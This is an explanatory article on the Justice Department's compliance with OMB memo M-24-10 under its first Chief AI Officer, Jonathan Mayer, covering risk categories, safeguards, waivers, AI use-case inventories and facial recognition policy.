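# Jonathan Mayer and the Justice Department's compliance with the federal AI memo M-24-10

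## What the memo required and who was responsible at the Justice Department

M-24-10 was a US government memo on how federal agencies had to govern their own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, issued it on March 28, 2024, and replaced it in April 2025. Agencies had to name an official in charge of AI, publish a yearly list of their AI uses, and put safeguards on any use that seriously affected people's rights or safety. An agency that could not apply the safeguards had to stop that use unless it had an extension or a waiver.

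These rules directly affected the Department of Justice (DOJ) because OMB counted many policing tools, from face recognition to license plate readers, among the uses that affect rights. Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton computer scientist with a law degree, was responsible for the department's compliance as its first Chief AI Officer (CAIO). Each agency's CAIO coordinates its AI use and decides on risk classifications and waivers.

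### Legal basis, scope and deadlines

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, addressed the memo to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) was based on one executive order and two statutes. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued on October 30, 2023, was the source of the CAIO posts and the governance boards. The AI in Government Act of 2020 was the basis for the compliance plans, in which agencies publicly explain how they will meet the memo's requirements. The Advancing American AI Act supported parts of the agencies' AI strategies and OMB's work on AI contracts. A later president could revoke the order but not the statutes, which only Congress could repeal.

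The memo applied to new and existing AI, whether an agency built it or bought it. It excluded AI in national security systems and exempted elements of the Intelligence Community from both the inventory and the safeguards. An exclusion that matters particularly for a law enforcement department applied when DOJ examined a company's AI tool because the company was the target of an investigation. The memo still covered DOJ's use of the same tool to investigate someone else. Young noted that the memo created no rights or obligations for the public, so a person harmed by a noncompliant use could not rely on the memo itself in a claim against the agency.

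For a large department such as DOJ, the main duties fell due in this order:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| May 27, 2024 (60 days) | Designate a CAIO and convene an AI governance board |
| September 24, 2024 (180 days) | Send OMB a compliance plan and publish it |
| December 1, 2024 | Apply the minimum practices to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, or stop using it |
| March 28, 2025 (365 days) | Publish a strategy for removing barriers to responsible AI use |
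| Every year | Publish an inventory of AI use cases |

Young required an inventory at least annually but set no calendar date, and she left the details to later instructions, which OMB issued on August 14, 2024. The inventory lists AI use cases, which are specific purposes for which an agency uses AI. Starting with the 2024 inventory, agencies had to mark which use cases affected rights or safety, describe the risks and explain how they were managing those risks. An agency still had to release totals for the uses it could not list individually, including how many affected rights or safety, and state whether those complied with the safeguards.

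The memo also required the CAIO in a large agency to hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. The deputy head of the agency had to chair the governance board, with the CAIO as vice-chair, and agencies could not give either role to anyone else. The full board, including the deputy head, had to meet at least twice a year.

### Which uses counted as affecting rights or safety

Both of the memo's risk categories depend on how much a decision relies on the AI's output. AI is rights-impacting if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. That decision or action must also have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities in areas such as housing and employment, or on access to critical government services.

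Safety-impacting AI has a somewhat wider definition. It includes AI whose output directly produces an action or is a principal basis for a decision, where that action or decision could significantly harm human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

Young did not leave agencies to apply these definitions from scratch. An appendix to the memo lists purposes that OMB presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and its entry on law enforcement is long. On the rights side it includes:

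- predicting crime, offenders, victims or repeat offending
- identifying suspects, and matching faces, fingerprints, irises or gait
- reading license plates to track vehicles over time, and detecting gunshots
- monitoring social media or prisons
- forensic analysis of criminal evidence, including forensic genetics
- cyber intrusions during an investigation
- determinations on sentencing, parole, probation, bail or pretrial detention

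The safety-related uses listed in the appendix include detecting weapons or violent acts, controlling access to government buildings, and controlling robots in law enforcement settings.

A use fell under the presumption if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. That is a lower bar than being a principal basis for a decision, so a department could argue that a use met the first test but not the second. For example, identifying suspects is on the list, but if a face-matching tool only supplies leads, a department could contend that the detective's later work, not the match, is the principal basis for an arrest. The CAIO could accept such an argument and remove the use from the category, but only with a documented risk assessment of that system in its particular context. The CAIO had to make this decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days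 and reassess it if circumstances changed significantly. The agency also had to publish a summary of the decision, so far as law and policy allowed.

### The minimum practices

The memo calls the safeguards for AI in either category "minimum practices." Nine apply to all such AI, and six more apply to rights-impacting AI.

| | All rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Added for rights-impacting AI |
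|---|---|---|
| **Before use** | Complete an impact assessment; test performance in a real-world context; obtain an independent evaluation | Assess effects on equity and fairness, and mitigate discrimination; consult affected communities and the public |
| **During use** | Monitor the system; review its risks regularly; mitigate new risks; train its operators; provide extra human oversight where a decision could significantly affect rights or safety; give public notice in plain language | Monitor for discrimination; notify people of adverse decisions; offer human review and possible remedy; offer a way to opt out in favor of a human |

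Much of the rest built on the impact assessment, in which an agency had to state the AI's purpose and expected benefit, preferably with numbers, as well as the risks, the people most affected and how the system might fail. The agency also had to examine where the data came from, how good it was and whether it represented the conditions in which the AI would work. Young told agencies not to use the AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks.

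Testing then had to imitate real conditions as closely as possible. An agency without access to a product's code or data could query the product and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The independent evaluator could not have worked directly on developing the system but could belong to the same agency, and the CAIO or an internal oversight board could conduct the evaluation. People had to review a running system at least once a year and after any significant modification, with new real-world testing each time.

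For rights-impacting AI, an agency had to find out whether accuracy or reliability differed significantly between demographic groups, and whether the model might use other attributes as stand-ins for race, age or another protected characteristic. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions, consistent with applicable law.

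Several of these duties were weaker in criminal investigations. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely for such an investigation. They also did not have to consult the person under investigation, though Young suggested that consulting civil society groups or academics might be appropriate instead. They could delay notice of an adverse decision, for example until shortly before a defendant's trial, and could omit sensitive law enforcement information from the public description of a system. The duties that still applied in full were mostly internal, such as assessment, testing, monitoring and training. For much of DOJ's work, people outside the department would therefore depend on what it chose to publish about how it carried out those duties.

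### Extensions and waivers

OMB could grant an agency a non-renewable extension of up to one year for a particular use of AI that could not feasibly meet the minimum practices by December 1, 2024. The agency had to apply before October 15, 2024, with a detailed justification, a description of how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and a plan for reaching full compliance. The memo does not require extensions to be published.

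An agency's own CAIO could grant a waiver, which removed a requirement altogether. The CAIO had to determine in writing, from a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For the opt-out requirement only, a CAIO could also cite undue hardship to the agency or show that the human alternative would be less fair.

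Waivers had no fixed end date. The CAIO could revoke one at any time, had to reassess it after significant changes, and could not delegate the decision. The disclosure rules were stricter than for extensions. The CAIO had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the supporting evidence, and the agency had to certify every year that its waivers remained valid. The agency also had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allowed.

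This arrangement gave a great deal of power to one official, whose duties also included promoting AI within the agency. An extension needed OMB's approval in advance, but the CAIO could grant a waiver and notify OMB afterward.

### Mayer's appointment

DOJ had filled the post before OMB issued the memo. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced Mayer's appointment on February 22, 2024, according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. Attorney General taps professor to lead new technology-focused roles* (2024). Mayer had been at work since the end of January. He had committed to at least 12 months and planned to return to the university afterwards, according to Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser* (2024). The appointment met the requirement for a CAIO in Biden's executive order, according to FedScoop's *DOJ picks Princeton computer scientist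 as its chief AI officer*. When OMB issued M-24-10 five weeks after the announcement, agencies that already had a CAIO needed only to check whether that person required more authority.

Mayer was then an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs, with a doctorate in computer science and a law degree from Stanford. His research dealt with technology and law, especially criminal procedure, national security and consumer protection. He had also worked in government as technology adviser to Kamala Harris in the Senate and chief technologist of the Federal Communications Commission's Enforcement Bureau, according to his Princeton University faculty page, *Jonathan Mayer*.

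Garland gave Mayer two jobs at once, according to the Department of Justice press release *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer*. As Chief Science and Technology Advisor, Mayer was to advise the department's leaders on cybersecurity, AI and other technical matters and help recruit technical staff. As CAIO, he was to work on AI across the department and with other agencies, and lead a new Emerging Technology Board (ETB). Both jobs were in the Office of Legal Policy, which develops policy for the department and advises its leadership. The Chief Information Officer, not that office, runs the department's computer systems. The press release quotes Garland on the appointment but not Mayer.

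### The structure in the compliance plan

The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, dated October 2024, after the September deadline, is the fullest account of how DOJ meant to meet the memo's requirements. Under the plan, the CAIO reports to the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, and coordinates with DOJ's components (its bureaus, divisions and offices).

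The ETB was the department's governance board under the memo. Twenty components had representatives on it, including the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Bureau of Prisons, the Civil Rights Division and the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties. Five leadership offices also took part regularly. Members voted, staffed working groups and carried information back to their components. The plan does not list the Office of the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. OMB had asked agencies to consider including their inspector general's office but had not required it.

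The ETB did not clearly match the memo on one point, its leadership. OMB wanted each agency's deputy head to chair the board and the CAIO to serve as vice-chair, with no substitutes. At DOJ, the CAIO usually chaired the board, and the Deputy Attorney General took over "when in attendance". This might still have worked as OMB intended if the Deputy Attorney General attended at least twice a year, but the department's plan included no meeting schedule.

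A component reporting a new or changed use would first say whether it thought the use affected rights or safety. The ETB would review that view and consult the component, and the CAIO would then decide. Uses on OMB's list would stay in the risk categories "absent unusual facts" that made a particular one significantly less risky than usual. Waivers would go through a similar process, and the department said it aimed to make minimal use of them. It had no criteria beyond the memo's for deciding on risk or waivers.

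Components were responsible for carrying out the minimum practices. The Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties would coordinate a new AI impact assessment, modeled on the department's existing privacy reviews. Some components also had their own bodies, such as the FBI's AI Ethics Council and the DEA's Emerging Technology Board, but these could not replace the department's process.

The CAIO's strongest power was to stop a use of AI. If rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI lacked the minimum practices and had no waiver, the CAIO would suspend its deployment or, if it was already running, direct the component to stop using it. The department planned to enforce such orders through its existing procedures for technology that breaks privacy or IT rules. But it made the decisions of the CAIO and the ETB subject to its general chain of command, citing the provisions that place the department's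 functions under the Attorney General and let the Deputy Attorney General exercise the same authority. A component could therefore take its objection to a stop order to the CAIO's superiors.

### The limits that the department admitted

The Department of Justice acknowledged in the plan that a shortage of resources and its existing hiring authorities limited its ability to build an AI workforce. Mayer led a new team of technologists in the Office of Legal Policy, which was seeking new hiring powers and mapping the technical skills the department already had. The Civil Rights Division had appointed its first chief technologist, and the Antitrust Division was adding data scientists. The department gave no figures for the size or budget of Mayer's team, so it is hard to judge whether the team had enough resources for such a large task. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* for 2024 drew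 on reports from 42 components and had 241 entries.

Another difficulty was that most of the AI systems the department used were commercial products, and it generally had no access to their code, models or data. OMB had foreseen this and let agencies rely instead on vendors' descriptions and on tests of a product's outputs. But agencies still had to trust vendors on many points, especially what data a model was trained on. The ETB was to consider how to obtain more access through procurement, which would help mainly with future contracts.

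### Mayer's departure and the end of the memo

Mayer left in early 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a list of officials updated on October 19, 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "AI".) The timing fits both the 12 months he had promised and the change of administration in January 2025.

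It is unclear who followed him. The Department of Justice's *Fiscal Year 2025 Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026) mentions the CAIO's work on the 2025 inventory, so DOJ had a CAIO at some point in 2025, but the report doesn't name the official. From May 21 to June 5, 2026, the department advertised Mayer's old double post in a job listing titled *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer/Chief Science and Technology Advisor*. The new holder would report to the Assistant Attorney General for Legal Policy "or as otherwise delegated", whereas the 2024 plan had the CAIO reporting to the Deputy Attorney General. In October 2026, GovCIO Media still listed the department's CAIO as unknown.

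In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the memo's three legal bases. In April 2025, OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that OMB kept some requirements, including CAIOs and use case inventories. The new memo shifted the emphasis toward faster adoption, with innovation, governance and public trust as its three pillars, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. It also replaced the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI with a single category, high-impact AI. In April 2026, the Department of Justice still listed an interim AI policy and a new AI strategy and compliance plan among the documents it had yet to complete.

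## How the department listed its uses of AI

Federal agencies already had to list their uses of AI before M-24-10. Executive Order 13960, which Trump issued in December 2020, required an inventory but limited it to "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses. Under that rule, the Justice Department left facial recognition off its lists for 2022 and 2023. OMB tightened the rules in 2024, and the inventory the department prepared under Mayer was about 16 times as long as the previous one.

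| Inventory | Entries | Entries from the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | 15 | 5 |
| 2024 | 241 | 19 |
| 2025 | 315 | 50 |

### The lists for 2022 and 2023

For 2022, DOJ published a one-page list of four AI uses. The DEA used machine learning to work out where samples of heroin and cocaine came from. The FBI scored incoming tips so staff would read the most urgent ones first. The Justice Management Division, which handles administration, used software to find similar rules on how long to keep records. The Tax Division was testing a tool that searched documents for material covered by attorney-client privilege.

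The 2023 list was longer and included more policing tools. DOJ disclosed that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) used cities' ShotSpotter systems, which detect and locate suspected gunfire. ATF also used CopLink X, which searches about a billion documents, including arrest records, mugshots and license plate reader hits, from some 2,000 state and local agencies. The FBI was beginning to adapt Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis product, to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images and videos.

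Rekognition can also match faces, but DOJ didn't mention that in the entry. Neither list had an entry for facial recognition, though the department was using it. In September 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FBI had used facial recognition services since 2018 and the US Marshals Service since 2019, and that both were still using them in April 2023. The DEA had stopped in August 2021, so leaving its use off the 2022 list is easier to defend.

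### Why an auditor approved a list that advisers criticized

Three months later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies and found gaps or errors in 15 of them. DOJ was one of the five agencies that had given full information about every use they reported.

GAO compared the inventories with instructions from the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of senior federal technology officials. For each use, an agency had to give identifying details, a contact, a summary, the stage of development and whether the entry could be made public. GAO also looked for entries that did not belong, such as duplicates, research projects and software that was not AI. These checks could not detect a tool that an agency had never listed. DOJ had only four entries to get right, while NASA had 390.

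The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, reached a much harsher conclusion in February 2024, the month DOJ announced Mayer's appointment. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) criticized DOJ for disclosing nothing about the use of license plate readers or about facial recognition at the FBI, the DEA, ATF or the Marshals Service. The committee's law enforcement subcommittee, which helped prepare the document, included an assistant police chief, an executive from the data company Palantir and an official of the American Civil Liberties Union.

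The committee said it had asked GAO how DOJ could have met every inventory requirement with such large omissions. GAO replied that the department had left these programs out because it considered them "sensitive". No one outside DOJ had to approve that judgment. The committee was therefore really objecting to the rules, since the department had followed them as written.

Agencies could report a use to OMB and mark it as unsuitable for the public. By GAO's count, 353 of the 1,241 uses reported across government were not public, but DOJ reported only four uses, all of them public. The tools it considered sensitive were therefore missing from the government's internal list as well.

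NAIAC accepted that police have good reasons to keep some operational details secret. It argued that a tool's existence is rarely one of those details, especially when an agency has already disclosed it elsewhere. The FBI, for instance, had described its facial recognition system in a 2019 privacy assessment.

The committee wanted OMB and the council to start from a strong presumption that agencies would disclose every law enforcement use of AI. An agency could withhold only information whose release would substantially undermine ongoing investigations or put officers or the public at risk. It would have to document each exclusion and get its chief AI officer's approval, and the decision would be subject to oversight.

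### The new reporting rules

OMB adopted part of this proposal in its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), which it issued that August to replace the earlier instructions. An agency could now keep a use off the public list only if sharing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It had to justify the decision, and wanting to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law was not a valid reason. If only some details were sensitive, the agency had to publish the rest. It also had to report a withheld use to OMB whenever it could.

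This was still looser than the committee's test, because FOIA's exemption for law enforcement records is not limited to ongoing investigations. OMB also did not create an outside body to review what agencies withheld.

Other changes were bound to make the lists longer. Agencies had to include AI features inside other software, and planned uses once they had committed money or approved a formal plan. They had to keep retired uses on the list, marked as retired. If they were unsure whether something counted, they were supposed to include it. Research projects remained exempt unless they significantly influenced decisions about individuals or were due to move into operation.

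OMB also required agencies to state the purpose, expected benefits and outputs of every use, and whether it relied entirely on commercial products. For systems further along, they had to answer additional questions about personal data, access to the code and whether the model used demographic variables.

### How DOJ collected the entries

The Department of Justice set out its process for 2024 in the compliance plan:

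1. The department would write a standard template and instructions for its components, based on M-24-10, OMB's guidance and its experience with earlier inventories.
2. Its leadership would send component heads a memorandum explaining what they had to do.
3. Staff would meet component representatives in focus groups to answer questions.
4. Components would report all their uses of AI, except for specific kinds that the ETB and the CAIO had exempted.
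5. The department would put the answers in an AI governance database.
6. Working groups, the ETB and the CAIO would check the answers for completeness and consistency.
7. The ETB would search purchasing, IT and privacy records for uses that components had missed.
8. The CAIO would certify that every use left off the inventory met a uniform set of criteria.

The search of other records was the best protection against underreporting, because the rest of the process relied on components to recognize and report their own AI. But a purchasing record might not show that a vendor had added AI to a product the department already owned.

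The certification was close to what NAIAC had proposed, because one named official would be responsible for every omission. But that official worked for the department whose secrets were at stake. DOJ promised to publish the criteria and specific examples alongside the inventory.

It is only partly clear how closely the department followed this plan. Its inventory page reported that all 42 components had responded, that component heads had taken part, and that ETB representatives and a working group had reviewed the submissions with the CAIO. The page doesn't mention the search of purchasing and other records or the CAIO's certifications. It has a short note on withholding but not the promised examples. It also gives no total for the uses left off the list, although M-24-10 required agencies to release one.

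### The 2024 inventory

The Department of Justice counted 241 entries, a 1,507% increase from the 15 on its 2023 list. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, an article about the 2025 inventory, put the number from "two years ago" at four, but that was the total for 2022.

Sources also differ slightly on the 2024 total. DOJ's *Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026) for fiscal year 2024 gives 240, as does OMB, but the report repeats the 1,507% increase. A total of 240 would be an increase of exactly 1,500%, so the percentage must come from the count of 241.

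The increase is a poor measure of how quickly DOJ was adopting AI, because much of it probably came from the broader rules and a more thorough search. The list also included tools already in use, such as the Marshals Service's facial recognition. Federal agencies listed 710 uses for 2023, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*, and eventually listed 2,133 for 2024. The government-wide total tripled while DOJ's grew sixteenfold, which suggests that the department's earlier list left out many uses.

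The Department of Justice combined some uses of AI, so an entry is not the same as an AI system. If several components used the same commercial tool for the same single purpose, DOJ could list it once for the whole department. A tool with two purposes could not be combined this way. This avoided repetition, but one entry could represent a product used by two components or twenty.

DOJ also grouped its "eLitigation" tools, the software its lawyers use to manage evidence and documents. One such tool is Everlaw, a cloud service that DOJ staff use to review records from investigations and lawsuits. The AI features in these tools varied too much for the department to treat them all as posing the same risk to people's rights. It had begun to write a single policy for them.

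For sensitive law enforcement information, the department applied the FOIA standard and said it leaned toward publishing part of an entry rather than withholding all of it. In 2022 and 2023, it had left out whole programs. For example, the Marshals Service first reported using Clearview AI in the 2024 inventory, at least five years after it began using facial recognition services, according to FedScoop. Clearview AI built its facial recognition database from billions of images on the internet.

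The FBI accounted for only 19 of the 241 entries, or 8%, a small share for an agency of its size and technical reach. Without a total for the withheld uses, readers cannot tell whether the FBI used little AI, had many of its tools grouped with those of other components, or kept much of its work off the list. DOJ described the inventory as unfinished and said it was still collecting information.

### Late publication

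OMB's deadline was December 16, 2024. The next day, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, an online collection of the agencies' lists, covered 1,757 uses at 37 agencies, but DOJ was not among them. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, still reported 37 agencies in *AI in Action*, a post summarizing the results on January 15, 2025.

DOJ's page was last updated on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump took office, so the department may have posted the list a little earlier. It may also have sent OMB its entries before publishing them. The department gives no reason for the delay on the page, but the ETB was still designing the collection process in October, which left it about two months to gather and check reports from 42 components.

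The delay left DOJ out of OMB's December count of federal AI uses that affected rights or safety, the ones the government considered most sensitive. That count was 227. By January 23, OMB had added DOJ and three other agencies, and the total had risen to 351. The other three had no such uses, so DOJ accounted for the whole increase of 124, more than a third of the new total.

### Comparison with other agencies

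OMB's count of January 23, 2025, shows how unusual DOJ's inventory was:

| Agency | Listed uses | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| The other 38 agencies | 1,481 | 48 | 3% |
| All 41 agencies | 2,133 | 351 | 16% |

About 52% of DOJ's listed uses were classed as affecting rights, safety or both. The other agencies together listed 1,893 uses, and 227 of them, or about 12%, were classed that way. Most of those 227 belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. DOJ had 11% of the government's listed uses but 35% of those classed as affecting rights or safety.

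By these numbers, DOJ had one of the largest compliance tasks in government. It had to put safeguards on more than a hundred uses by its own classification, while most agencies had few or none that needed them. A high share of uses needing safeguards was also to be expected, because OMB presumed that many policing activities affect rights.

But the numbers don't show that DOJ's AI was more dangerous than other agencies' or that the department was more careless with it. A cautious agency that puts every doubtful case in a risk category will have a higher share than one that argues the presumptions don't apply. Homeland Security also does a lot of law enforcement, yet it placed only 19% of its uses in these categories. It may have had more routine uses or read the definitions more narrowly, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

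DOJ's way of counting affects the comparison too. The sensitive share would look larger if DOJ combined ordinary office tools into single entries, and smaller if it withheld sensitive policing tools. The totals include planned and retired uses, so 124 is not the number of sensitive systems that DOJ was running.

### The 2025 inventory

The inventory continued after M-24-10 ended because Congress had also required it in the Advancing American AI Act. DOJ's *Super Intelligence* page still cites that law as the basis for the yearly list.

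DOJ published its 2025 inventory in early 2026, after a government shutdown delayed agencies' reports. It had 315 entries, about 31% more than the year before. Of these, 188 were in active use, according to Weslan Hansen of the trade publication MeriTalk, and law enforcement accounted for about 62% of the deployed uses. The FBI went from 19 entries to 50, and the Civil Division, which represents the government in civil cases, went from one to 17. Together they accounted for nearly two-thirds of the net increase.

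The department classified 114 of the entries (36%) as high-impact, compared with 52% in the two earlier risk categories. The definition had since changed, so the drop does not necessarily mean that DOJ's AI had become less sensitive.

FedScoop described several of the entries:

- **Clearview AI, Marshals Service.** The tool helps identify people under investigation by suggesting possible matches. DOJ stated that a match is only a lead, is "never grounds for law enforcement actions" and needs confirmation by other means.
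- **Amazon Rekognition, Marshals Service.** The agency was considering the software as a way to find duplicate prisoner records, by comparing each new face with those already in its system. It was not yet in use.
- **BRAVO Classification, Bureau of Prisons.** Statistical techniques predict whether newly admitted prisoners are likely to break the rules, and the bureau assigns them a security level accordingly.
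- **Airline travel intelligence, ATF.** Machine learning picks out "atypical" routes or passenger movements in travel data.

The FBI now had three entries clearly labeled as facial recognition. All three had 2025 deployment dates, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*, although GAO had traced the bureau's use of such services back to 2018. The entries may describe newer systems, but a reader who saw only the dates would think the FBI started using the technology later than it did.

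DOJ again combined widely used tools into department-wide entries. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* noted that such entries can hide differences in how components use the same product.

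## How the department handled safeguards, extensions and waivers

DOJ classified 124 of its listed uses of AI as affecting rights or safety. By December 1, 2024, each one in operation had to follow the minimum practices or have an extension or waiver. In October 2024, the department described how it would assess such uses, but it published very little about what happened to them afterward.

### An illustration of the planned process

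In a hypothetical case that illustrates DOJ's written procedure, investigators at the US Marshals Service upload a still from a security camera to a commercial facial recognition service, which returns a list of possible matches.

Under the Department of Justice's compliance plan, the Marshals Service would first give its view on whether its use of face matching affected people's rights. It might argue that it treats a match only as a lead, so no arrest depends mainly on the software. The ETB would advise the CAIO, who would decide whether unusual facts justified an exception to OMB's presumption that face matching by police affects rights.

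The argument about leads would probably fail that test. In its December 3, 2024, report to the president, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, the department recommended that police treat facial recognition results as leads that need corroboration, so a use that only followed this advice would hardly be unusual.

The Marshals Service would then work with the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties on an AI impact assessment. Some of the hardest questions would be about the photos, because some commercial services take them from social media and other websites. DOJ warned that the information attached to such photos is generally less reliable, complete and current than government identification records, so it can mislead investigators.

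The department modeled these assessments on its privacy reviews, which had weaknesses. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that DOJ components had not addressed all the privacy requirements for the facial recognition services they used. It recommended that the department address them and check how well components followed its privacy process. Both recommendations were still open in January 2026, and DOJ had given no expected completion date. An AI assessment that relied on the same components to do the paperwork could have the same problem.

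Testing would come next, and DOJ was starting a program to measure how AI performed in real-world settings. For facial recognition, the main questions are how often the system finds the right person when that person is in the database, how often it wrongly suggests someone else, and whether the error rates differ between demographic groups. DOJ cited seven documented mistaken arrests associated with the technology, almost all of Black people.

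The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, had tested more than 350 algorithms on database searches. But DOJ explained that these results might not carry over to investigations. NIST mostly used pictures of people close to the camera, facing or nearly facing it, in adequate light. A security camera may capture someone far away, in the dark, from above or with part of the face hidden. NIST was preparing to resume tests on images from video, but those tests might not measure demographic differences.

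The Marshals Service would therefore need evidence from conditions closer to its own. For instance, it could submit security camera images of people whose identities it already knew and count the correct and incorrect results for each group.

Reviewers who had not helped develop the system would examine the assessment and the test results, and the CAIO would decide whether the use complied. If it did, the Marshals Service could continue, with regular monitoring and trained staff. Otherwise, the CAIO would have to grant a waiver or stop the use, unless OMB had allowed more time.

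### The facial recognition policy that stayed interim

DOJ had started writing rules for facial recognition before M-24-10 existed. In September 2023, GAO reported that DOJ had fallen behind on a department-wide policy and that three of its law enforcement agencies had no specific guidance on facial recognition and civil rights. At the FBI, 196 staff had used one facial recognition service, but only 10 had completed training in the technology.

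The department issued an interim policy that December. It covers the scope of use, training, privacy, civil liberties and risks to civil rights, and requires components to track the facial recognition systems they use. The FBI made training mandatory in a separate directive the same month. GAO then closed its recommendation about the department-wide policy, although the policy was still interim.

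In October 2024, the Department of Justice said it was working on a final policy that would incorporate M-24-10's requirements. It also planned regular meetings with outside groups, partly to get their views on facial recognition.

By March 2026, ATF and the DEA had both told GAO that the final policy was on hold, according to updates to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). As a result, ATF had not drafted a policy of its own, and the DEA had paused work on its draft. GAO had recommended in June 2021 that both agencies assess the risks of using facial recognition systems owned by outside organizations, but neither had done so. The missing assessment matters less at the DEA, which had stopped using facial recognition services in August 2021. GAO gives no date or reason for the hold, so it is unclear whether the hold began before or after the change of administration.

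The FBI and the Marshals Service had made more progress. Since August 2022, FBI staff have had to coordinate purchases of facial recognition systems with a central branch that tracks and evaluates them. Since October 2022, Marshals Service staff have needed approval from the agency's lawyers and its Investigative Operations Division to use the technology. The Marshals Service later completed an initial privacy assessment of a commercial system. In June 2025, the FBI provided GAO with assessments of the privacy and accuracy risks of several such systems.

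The best-documented safeguards on facial recognition at DOJ therefore came from the two agencies' own rules and GAO's recommendations, not from M-24-10. They also covered less than the memo required. An agency could identify a system's risks on paper, as GAO had asked, without testing the system in real conditions or having it independently evaluated.

### A timetable that depended on extensions

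DOJ never planned to meet the memo's deadline in full:

| Safeguard | M-24-10's deadline | DOJ's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | All by December 1, 2024 | Priority uses in 2024, all uses in 2025 |
| Real-world testing | All by December 1, 2024 | Pilot tests of selected uses in 2024, all uses in 2025 |
| Other minimum practices | All by December 1, 2024 | No dates given |

The Department of Justice said it expected to need extensions to keep to this schedule, but an extension could last only until December 1, 2025. If the department took all of 2025, as its plan allowed, some AI uses would still have missed the extended deadline by up to a month.

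Applying for the extensions was also difficult. By October 15, 2024, DOJ had to identify each use of AI that needed more time and request an extension for it, but the ETB was still designing the process for collecting information about those uses that month. DOJ could have requested extensions for well-known systems such as facial recognition, but it might have missed tools that components had not yet reported.

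The department also didn't explain which uses would have priority. It could have started with those most likely to harm people or those easiest to assess. That choice mattered because a use outside the priority group might operate for another year without an impact assessment.

### No public count of extensions or waivers

The Department of Justice had promised to make minimal use of waivers. Its chief AI officer would record the reasons for each decision, issue guidance when a case raised a significant new question, and publish the status of waivers as far as possible.

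The CAIO had no criteria beyond the memo's, and so had a lot of discretion. For example, a vendor might refuse to provide information the department needed for an impact assessment. DOJ did not say whether the tool's importance to investigators would then justify a waiver, or whether it would expect them to manage without the tool.

Under OMB's rules, the public should have been able to see what the department decided. For each listed use that affected rights or safety, OMB required an agency to state whether it had:

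- requested an extension
- completed an impact assessment
- tested the AI in real conditions
- obtained an independent evaluation
- set up a process to monitor the system

Agencies also had to publish summaries of their waivers, and Young required an agency with no active waivers to say so publicly.

The Department of Justice's inventory page, last updated in January 2025, does not include waiver summaries or a statement that there were no waivers. The department wrote that more information, "including risk mitigation strategies, will be forthcoming". A year later, Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the department had failed for the second year in a row to report how it was carrying out the safeguards.

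The public record does not show whether DOJ had any extensions or waivers, or on what basis particular tools stayed in use. Clearview AI, for example, appeared in the Marshals Service's entries for both 2024 and 2025. The agency may have met the requirements, obtained an extension or waiver, persuaded the CAIO that the use was not rights-impacting, or continued without complying.

None of the extensions in the government-wide count can be attributed to DOJ. The *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), a federal web page, reports that OMB approved extensions for 206 uses that affected rights or safety. That figure dates from December 16, 2024, when agencies had reported 227 such uses. Those 227 did not include DOJ's 124, which OMB added only in January 2025.

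Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses that affected rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. The same caution applies to these more favorable figures, which also date from December 16 and don't show DOJ's progress.

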